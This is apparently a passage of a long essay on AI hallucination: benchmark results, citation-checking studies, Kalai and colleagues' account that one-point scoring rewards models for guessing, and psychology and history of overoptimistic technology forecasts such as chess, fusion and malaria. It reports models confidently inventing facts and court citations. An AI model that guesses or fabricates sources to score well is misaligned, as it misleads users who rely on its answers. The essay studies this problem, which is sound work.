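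The 4% figure has caused this kind of confusion. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) says Google's model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. But the rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also lists it among the models that answer at least 45% correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of the questions, and the model is wrong on no more than about 2.3% of the total.

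A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The model in third place, at 8%, has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. It gets this rate by declining nearly all the questions it can't answer. Nobody would choose it as a source of expert knowledge because its rate is low.

### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to professional work. They started conversations with questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, then had another AI model ask two follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims, and a separate program checked whether the sources existed and supported the claims. For programming, it looked instead for invented software packages and functions.

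The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than invented details. On the research questions, 38.6% of the claims Opus made without search had a faulty reference, compared with 7.0% with search. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. In one case a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA and claimed that SimpleQA's questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

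Part of the problem looks fixable. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues expect more computing time and more faithful reading of sources to reduce the unsupported details. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. In another test of 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when an artwork or paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suspect that little-known items leave just enough traces in the training data for the models to guess. Bender's prediction about where the errors would end up has been fairly accurate.

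The checking program agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. That agreement is high enough to show that the rates are high, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

### Why the measures disagree

The same technology thus has an error rate of 5% in one test and 30% in another.

| Test | What the model has to do | Web search | Result |
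|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer a short question | Yes | GPT-5: about 5% of questions not answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer an expert question or decline | No | Fable 5.2: about 12% of questions answered wrongly |
| HalluHard | Hold a conversation and cite sources | Yes | Opus 4.5: 30% |
| HalluHard | The same | No | Opus 4.5: 60% |

A short question gives a model one chance to be wrong, while a long answer may contain dozens of claims. Error rates also depend on whether the model may decline to answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.5 Haiku (39% against 16%), but it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Haiku on only about 22%, because Haiku declined far more often. The tests also define errors differently. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so a true statement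 with the wrong citation counts as one. The other two tests check whether the answer is true.

Court cases are an indirect measure of how often models fabricate citations. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions after two lawyers cited 15 nonexistent cases. The count could have risen eightfold even if the models' error rate had halved, provided 16 times as many lawyers filed AI text without checking it. The count also depends on whether judges and opposing lawyers notice the fabrications, and on which models lawyers use.

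The count is good evidence about harm but poor evidence about the models. Better models may even increase the harm for a time, if people check less because the answers are usually right. Bar-Hillel had the same worry about fluent translations.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same ordinary questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and analysed 22 of those questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

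### Were the promises kept?

The more modest part of Altman's statement came true, as hallucinations were much less of a problem by the summer of 2025, at least for simple questions. But people were still talking about them, including Altman. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025), an article from 1 July, he found it interesting that people trusted ChatGPT so much, because "AI hallucinates". He said it should be a technology "that you don't trust that much".

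Suleyman's forecast is harder to judge because it didn't specify a test, even if we accept the 20% threshold that Marcus attributed to him. GPT-5 easily met that threshold in 2025 on short questions with web search. It did not come close on AA-Omniscience, where Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the best net score that November, was wrong on about 31% of the questions. Fable 5.2 has since met the threshold on that test, about a year late. On long answers with citations, the best result from Fan and colleagues was still above 20%. A supporter and a critic of the forecast can therefore both be right, depending on which test they use.

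People who bet on the question had the same trouble. The probability in Manifold's play-money market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* was 8% late that year, and in the follow-up, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, it was 40%. Each market's creator was to judge what counted as "fixed", so the prices may be below 100% partly because bettors were unsure what standard the creator would apply.

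Neither promise was worth much as evidence when it was made. Both had at least an approximate date, but no agreed test and no penalty for failure. In June 2023, a developer with a real solution could have said the same thing as one with only an encouraging trend. The models' great improvement afterwards supports the trend, but it doesn't make the promises more informative.

### Why models guess

A promise to fix hallucinations is easier to assess with a theory of what causes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one that partly blames the way AI companies train and test their models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so this explanation is more credible than one that flattered AI companies.

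The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into true and false. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. If a model can only guess which birthdays are correct, it will sort about half of them incorrectly, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

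Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one to know it. The theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how many more the model has never seen. More data helps, but there will always be people whose birthdays hardly anyone has written down. The theory extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which showed that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

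This does not make Bender right that the problem can't be fixed. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no further training. Someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a fixed list of facts, do sums with a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know", though few people would pay for it. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argues that hallucinations being inevitable in theory doesn't explain the errors people meet in practice.

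The second part explains why later training has not removed the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it scores best if it always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

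Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering earns it an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it would score better by declining.

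Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks, not just in special tests for hallucination. Otherwise a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses, and its developer will be under pressure to make it guess too. No single company can easily remove that pressure, so whether a developer can keep even a sincere promise may depend on what other companies and benchmark designers do. Adding search doesn't remove the pressure either, because guessing still raises a model's score when the search finds nothing.

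The results on AA-Omniscience fit this account. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of around 80%, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate of all, at 4%. Such a large drop in one year suggests that much of the guessing was a habit that training could change, although the published scores don't show how Google did it. The benchmark takes off one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 50%, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than half sure. Even a leading net score therefore leaves room for many wrong answers.

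The theory also gives a better idea of what to ask a developer for. A company could say how many points its training takes off for a wrong answer, and outsiders could test whether the model's behaviour matches. It could also promise that by a certain date its model will answer at least 80% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and get fewer than 3% wrong. Both targets are necessary because a model could meet the second by declining every question.

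The two targets also need different work. Penalties for guessing can quite quickly get a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. To give the right answer, the model needs more knowledge or a successful search, and the next version may have neither for a fact that appears in one local newspaper.

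## Psychological reasons for expecting a quick fix

Many people expect a quick fix without hearing any developer promise one. Psychologists have studied several habits of judgment that could lead to this belief, though some of these habits should make people expect too little of a technology.

### Following a trend

De Bondt's *Betting on trends* (1993) examined nearly 38,000 forecasts of share prices and exchange rates. Non-experts expected rising prices to keep rising and falling prices to keep falling. But when they expected a rise, they thought the price could end up further below their forecast than above it.

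Someone who expects a share to keep rising because it has been rising will also expect a transcription system that has improved for two years to keep improving. The forecast about the transcription system is probably more likely to be right. If everyone expects a share to rise, buyers bid up the price at once, which leaves less of a rise to come. Expecting a technology to improve doesn't reduce its future improvement in this way.

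Professionals also forecast trends imperfectly. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* compared staff from a large bank's trading room with students, and found that people were underconfident when they gave probabilities but overconfident when they gave ranges. How confident an expert seems may therefore depend on whether they are asked for a probability or a range.

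### Flattening steep growth

Other experiments found that people underestimate trends. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition, and their answers were far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarizes the result with a formula. If a series grows as *e*^(*bx*), where *x* counts the steps, people continue it roughly as if it grew as *e*^(*βbx*), with *β* typically below 0.2. For example, if a quantity doubles at every step, it will be 32 times as large after five more steps, but a person with a *β* of 0.2 will expect it only to double.

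Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this much-cited study "seriously flawed" and presents it as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth. Newer experiments are therefore better evidence, and they also found that people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of a disease there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. The 115 people who were told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000, when the correct answer was 999,253. Another 111 people were told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Their median estimate was 256,000, which is 17 times higher but still much too low.

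The error was smaller when the disease spread more slowly, at 9% a day. The median estimate was then 5,000, and the true value was 12,923. When the question gave a doubling time of eight days instead of a daily rate, the median was 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,105.

A chart's scale also affects how much growth people expect. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people somewhat underestimated future growth on an ordinary scale and somewhat overestimated it on a logarithmic one. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so two people who see the same data on different scales may err in opposite directions.

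### When each tendency applies

Trend-following and flattening have opposite effects on forecasts, but one person can do both by expecting a change to continue in the same direction but by a smaller amount. For example, someone may expect a capability that has doubled every year to grow by only 50% next year.

In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) studied when people expect too much or too little. Their online participants played an adviser to a company, looked at 50 past sales figures and forecast the next eight. In the first experiment, which kept 662 people's data, the sales followed curves of different shapes with some random variation. People mostly forecast too little growth when the curve was getting steeper, and tended to forecast too much when its growth was slowing.

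A second experiment used straight lines and paid people for accuracy. People again overestimated the shallowest lines and underestimated the steepest. They also gave higher forecasts for the same line if they had seen it among steep lines, so the other examples affected what they thought of as normal growth. A person who mostly hears about fast-moving technologies may expect more of a slow one for the same reason, though the experiment did not test this.

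Harvey and Reimers think people have adapted to growth as it usually happens. Animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies tend to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On this account, people's forecasts flatten trends that are steeper than they are used to and steepen trends that are shallower. A third experiment supports this account, because people who saw only one series still made both errors, so seeing other series in the same session can't fully explain them.

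It is often sensible to flatten a trend, or forecast that it will slow down, because most trends do. Harvey and Reimers cite tests on 1,001 and 3,003 real series in which flattening the trends improved statistical forecasts, at least for forecasts further ahead. But a person who flattens a trend in technology will predict too little progress if the factors driving it keep growing, as they did for Moore's law.

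In the example of 100 problems, people are likely to expect too many fixes, because with constant effort the number of fixed problems rises more and more slowly, like the sales curves that people overestimate. METR's time horizons, however, have doubled every few months, and people are likely to underestimate that kind of growth. Someone could therefore overestimate how quickly known faults will be fixed while underestimating how quickly the system's abilities will grow.

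It's less clear how people judge a falling error rate. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people misjudged exponential series much less when the numbers fell than when they rose. But Harvey and Reimers report that in other experiments people flattened downward trends more than upward ones. Most of those experiments concerned quantities such as sales, where people may have expected managers to reverse the decline. No one has a reason to reverse a decline in errors, so the greater flattening of downward trends may not apply to error rates.

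Rotterdam School of Management reports that, in experiments with 357 students and 72 professional forecasters, some people's forecasts followed each change in sales while others' smoothed the changes out. It also reports that the two types can cancel out each other's errors when they work together.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses and asked when they would submit them. Four had not finished when the records ended. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by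 that date.

The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). Similarly, a developer who expects to fix one fault in six months and another in two years may be wrong about both dates but right about which fault is harder.

Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, explained it by contrasting two ways of making a forecast. People can imagine the steps that lead to the finished work, or they can use a base rate, such as how long similar projects took. They usually imagine the steps when the project is their own. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of the students' thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might arise and only 1% were about problems they had met in the past.

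Buehler and colleagues then tried to get students to use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments. The third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. In a separate study, observers predicted when the students in the first group would finish.

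| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who simply predicted | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled earlier assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Students who also applied their record to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% |

The students remembered that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but still expected to finish earlier this time. Only those who had to apply their record to the new assignment gave unbiased predictions, which were as likely to be too early as too late. Those predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, about the same as the 1.8 days for students who were only asked for a prediction.

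The same exercise is easy to do with a developer's promise. If a company's last three fixes each took twice as long as it said, a fix promised in one year can be expected to take two. Companies may resist this by blaming each delay on something unusual. In the tutorial experiment, students who finished late rated the cause as more temporary than students who finished on time did (4.5 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Each excuse may be true, but a new project will probably have an unusual problem of its own.

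Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers, whose work is very different from theses and tutorials, also consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. There is even more room for optimism when developers estimate how long a fault will take to fix, because they may not know what will fix it, whereas a student at least knows what finishing a thesis involves.

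The planning fallacy is a poor explanation of what the public believes, because customers observe the developer's project from outside, and the observers in this study expected the work to take longer than it did. The fallacy can explain why a sincere developer names a date that is too early, but outsiders will probably tend to doubt that date. They may still give it some weight, since the observers knew when each student expected to finish and tended to predict later dates for students who expected to finish later. However, the observers also knew the deadlines, which could have produced much of this agreement.

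### From performance to competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that people who see a machine perform a task credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. In his example, a program labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who said this would also know roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee and whether frisbees are edible, but the labelling programs of the time had no such knowledge.

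This habit encourages people to believe that the remaining failures are like the ones already fixed. If a chatbot explains a contract clause clearly, a reader may assume that it understands contract law, and so treat an invented court case as a slip. Someone who understands the law can easily correct a slip. But if the chatbot never had that understanding, its developer has to supply it, which may take much longer. Fluent language makes it easier to overestimate what the chatbot understands, as Bar-Hillel warned about smooth translations.

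Brooks's example is out of date, because current chatbots can look at a photograph and answer his questions about frisbees. His general point doesn't depend on the example, because a program may still have only some of the abilities that go together in people. But Brooks argued from examples and ran no experiment on how people judge machines.

### How people generalize from a language model's answers

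In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. Participants were not told which model it was. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

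People generalized between questions that seemed related, and did so regularly enough for Vafa and colleagues to train a program to predict when they would. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They did not assume, for example, that a model that knew about a television comedy could also do arithmetic.

Some of these generalizations were wrong. After seeing a correct answer about consumer spending, people became more confident that the model would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, got it wrong. Llama-2 also correctly answered a question about who was playing where in a football match after some players swapped positions, then failed an almost identical question. These are old models, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but users will still be misled when a model does one task well and fails at another they therefore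 expected it to do.

A better model can even be less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not ordinary calculus. A user who understands the weaker model gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user assumes the stronger model can do all three and asks it equal numbers of questions on each, so it gets a third of them wrong.

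To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight real models. If a person estimates a probability *b* that the model will answer correctly, the score is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, so a larger *α* gives more weight to recognizing the model's mistakes. The score corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99. Vafa and colleagues then rescaled the average scores to between 0 and 1.

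At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score (0.569) and the small model Alpaca the worst (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight scores at 99% are within 0.013 of one another and are based on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The estimates of *b* also came from the program that predicted people's judgments, not directly from people.

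The study supports the part of Brooks's argument that says people generalize from one performance to related abilities and are sometimes wrong. But participants did not also judge a person who had given the same answers, so the study can't show that they were basing their expectations on how a human would perform.

It also found a habit that works against optimism. The program predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer but in only 32% after a right one. Failure at an easy question could make people doubt that the model would manage a hard one. This is a reasonable inference about a person, but some systems solve Olympiad problems and still fail at tasks that look simple. The same tendency to generalize can therefore lead someone to make the opposite error and decide, after seeing one silly mistake, that the technology will never be any good.

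### Biased reasons and true beliefs

Few experiments have asked people to forecast how a technology will develop. Harvey and Reimers used sales charts, Buehler and colleagues used students' own work, and Vafa and colleagues asked what a model could do now, not what the next version would do. A more direct test would be to give people the history of a technology's fixed and unfixed failures, ask them when the rest will be fixed, and check their answers years later. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that these habits lead people to expect a quick fix remains a plausible guess.

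An expectation can be biased and still be correct. A customer may believe that a transcription system will soon handle overlapping voices only because it already seems so competent. If the developer is about to release a version that separates the voices before transcribing them, the customer will be right anyway. Bias can also make people too pessimistic, and forecasters have often expected too little of AI. An optimist can accuse a sceptic of underestimating a steep trend, and the sceptic can reply that the optimist is treating a program like a person. Both accusations may be true, but the two still have to find out whether the overlap errors are falling.

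## Forecasts that followed early success in other fields

Old forecasts are a more direct test than experiments with sales charts because their outcomes are now known. In computing, air travel, nuclear energy, malaria control and radiology, an impressive early success led well-informed people to expect much more within a few years or decades. Most of the predicted dates were wrong, for very different reasons.

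### Chess and theorem proving

In December 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic. The program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The National Academies memoir *Allen Newell* describes it as the landmark that people usually think of as the birth of AI. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal but poor chess on a reduced board, well enough to beat a beginner.

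In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also expected computers to write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. According to *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, the version published in 1958 based these forecasts on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing".

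Simon also predicted that the range of problems computers could handle would become "co-extensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

Dreyfus quotes Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, as writing in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". Gelernter pointed out that three years earlier most people had not expected the geometry program to exist by 1960. The sceptics' mistake about geometry was only weak evidence that machines would soon succeed in number theory.

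The early results were also less impressive than they sounded. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, praised Gelernter's program for a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The proof showed that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, but Dreyfus found it attributed to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

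The main obstacle in computer chess was the number of possible sequences of moves. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions, and looking three moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program considered only the seven most promising moves at each turn, which reduced a two-move search to 7⁴, or 2,401, positions. Its computer examined them in about eight minutes, or roughly five positions a second.

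IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was 40 million times the rate of 40 years earlier, equivalent to a doubling every 19 months. Better search methods also helped, but in Papert's terms the barrier was largely economic. Simon had hoped that programs would succeed by using rules of thumb, as people do. Hao Wang's program was an early sign that they might not need to, since it used no such rules and proved all 52 of the logic theorems in under five minutes.

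| Forecast | Due | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a stricter one |
| Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | 2026 at the latest |

The generous date for the second forecast is based on the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program by William McCune solved. The result was new, but perhaps not important. The Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that an AI system helped to prove in 2026, is certainly important. If "discover" means that the computer must also think of the theorem, even this proof doesn't count, because Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

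Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he expected to come true, and Gelernter's may have taken 20 times as long. But a similar forecast in the 1990s was correct. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still unbeaten, says that researchers had grossly underestimated the difficulty, yet predicts that a computer will defeat him, perhaps after a few more years. Programs were already beating grandmasters by then and needed only a little more improvement, whereas in 1957 the best evidence was a win against a beginner.

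### The speed of travel

In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters liked to plot the highest speed that people had reached against the date. The figures rose spectacularly.

| Year | Vehicle | Approximate top speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Bell X-1 rocket plane | 700 |
| 1956 | Bell X-2 rocket plane | 2,100 |
| 1961 | Vostok 1 spacecraft | 17,500 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 spacecraft | 24,800 |

Forecasts that extended curves of vehicle speed were accurate at first. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine recounted that US Air Force analysts had extended one such curve in 1953 and found that it reached the speed of a satellite within about four years. Few people believed the forecast, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Stine extended the curve further in the magazine *Analog* in 1961 and expected crewed vehicles to reach almost unlimited speeds by 1982.

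From 1947 to 1961, the human speed record grew 25-fold, doubling about every three years. Had that pace continued, people would have reached the speed of light, 671 million miles per hour, in about 2007. No one has travelled much faster than the crew of Apollo 10.

Relativity forbids a spacecraft from reaching the speed of light, but the trend failed long before that limit mattered. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards, and the speed it can gain is

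*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. The best chemical fuels in common use give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4, including losses to gravity and air, so the rocket must weigh eight times as much with fuel as without. Twice the speed gain requires a ratio of about 65, and three times requires more than 500. Dropping empty tanks on the way helps, but the fuel needed still grows exponentially with speed.

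The curve also hid several changes of method. Propeller planes, jets and rockets each had their own limit, and the record kept rising only because engineers moved from one to the next. Nothing comparable was ready to replace chemical rockets. The biophysicist John Platt argued in 1965 that many steep curves were S-curves approaching their upper limits, and he was right about travel.

Economic limits held back the speed of ordinary passenger travel even earlier. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 and cruised at about 600 miles per hour, and today's airliners fly slightly slower. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976. It was a technical success, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom meant it had to fly below the speed of sound over most land. Only two airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003.

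Air travel became much cheaper and safer after speeds levelled off, so a forecast in 1960 that flying would simply get better would have been right. Those who extended the speed curve had picked a measure that was about to stop improving.

### Nuclear energy

Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. By 1954 the United States had launched a nuclear submarine. That year Lewis Strauss, chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected great famines to end and people to live much longer.

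Defenders of nuclear power have often replied that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every nuclear plant in service. His agency did have a secret fusion programme, but *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this reading. The speech discussed fission, and when radio reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". The following year he described fusion power as a "very long range" prospect.

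Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry disagreed with him at once. The president of one utility called the forecast a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounted for $20 of a $100 bill, for example, a customer whose utility got its nuclear fuel for free would still pay $80 for the power station, the wires and the staff.

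Makhijani, of an institute critical of nuclear power, notes that several government and corporate studies had concluded by 1954 that nuclear power would not be cheap. A research director at General Electric had said in 1951 that it would be expensive. Strauss could therefore have learned of the obstacle from people in his own field. Nuclear power did succeed as a technology and now produces about a tenth of the world's electricity, but it has not made electricity too cheap to meter, as Strauss forecast.

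Forecasts for fusion power also followed the early success of fission. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted there that someone would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades". Scientific American reported this at the time as one of the conference's major surprises. Bhabha admitted that the technical problems were formidable, but noted that Fermi's first fission reactor was less than 15 years old. The hydrogen bomb had also shown that fusion could release enormous energy.

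The hard part of fusion was controlling the plasma, a gas of charged particles that has to be heated to around 100 million degrees and held away from the walls by magnetic fields. The plasma kept escaping, and instabilities troubled the experiments into the 1960s, according to a booklet from the UN's nuclear agency for the fiftieth anniversary of the second Geneva conference (IAEA, 2008). In early 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain that a machine called Zeta had achieved fusion, and newspapers announced a British sun, but the result turned out to be wrong.

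By the end of the second conference, that September, several leading researchers had become more cautious. Edward Teller thought that neutron damage to materials and other difficulties might make fusion uneconomic until the end of the century. Peter Thonemann expected to wait ten years to learn whether fusion power was possible and another ten to learn whether it was economic. Eduard Hintz, who attended as a young physicist, recalled that reporters would not accept "we don't know" as an answer, so scientists said "20 years or more". Hintz thinks giving any number might have been a mistake.

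Progress was nevertheless very fast once Soviet scientists developed the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Physicists measure the quality of a plasma by multiplying its density, its temperature and the time it holds its energy. The IAEA booklet puts the doubling time of this product at 1.8 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. At that pace it grows a thousandfold in 18 years. But the product doesn't measure whether a plant can withstand years of neutron bombardment or sell its electricity at a profit.

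Whether Bhabha's forecast has come true depends on what counts.

| Achievement | Date | Years after Bhabha's deadline of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| A tokamak produces 2 megawatts of fusion power | 1991 | 16 |
| Fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered to the target | 2022 | 47 |
| A facility generates more electricity than it uses | Not yet | At least 51 |

In 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered about 2 megajoules to a pellet of fusion fuel, which released about 3. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that no team has built a reactor that runs continuously or produces more energy than it uses, or proved that one can be economic.

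The largest project, ITER in France, is well behind schedule. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), its first plasma slipped from 2018 to 2025, and the current plan is to begin fusion in 2035. In late November 2026 engineers installed the seventh of its nine main modules, as described in Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a tenfold gain. But it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. A power station that turned a third of the 500 megawatts into electricity would get only about 167, so even a tenfold gain in the plasma would not have made this machine a net producer. (ITER is an experiment, and its designers never meant it to generate electricity.)

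Private companies expect to be faster. About 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). Helion plans to supply Microsoft by 2028 (TechSpot, 2026, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*). China's target is 2050 (World Nuclear News, 2026, *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities*). The European Commission has avoided naming a date for electricity. The strategy it announced in December 2026 aims to have the rules and financing for commercial plants ready by 2034 (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

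Some of these promises are better supported than Bhabha's was. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC, which was about 80% complete in August, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) was written for the company, but it gives reasons that outsiders can check. Reviewers had worried most about whether the company could build the new superconducting magnets, and it has now tested 13 of them. The tests give good reason to expect SPARC to get more energy from its plasma than it puts in, but much less reason to expect cheap electricity in the early 2030s, because they don't show how long the materials will last or what the plant will cost.

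### Malaria and smallpox

Malaria control had perhaps the most impressive early success. In the 1940s, health workers found that spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses killed mosquitoes for months. Malaria disappeared from the United States and much of southern Europe within a few years. In Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, recorded cases fell from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963.

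In 1955 the malariologist Paul Russell wrote that countries, however poor and whatever their climate, could now afford "to banish malaria completely from their borders". The World Health Organization began a global eradication campaign the same year. In 1969 it gave up on eradicating malaria within a fixed time.

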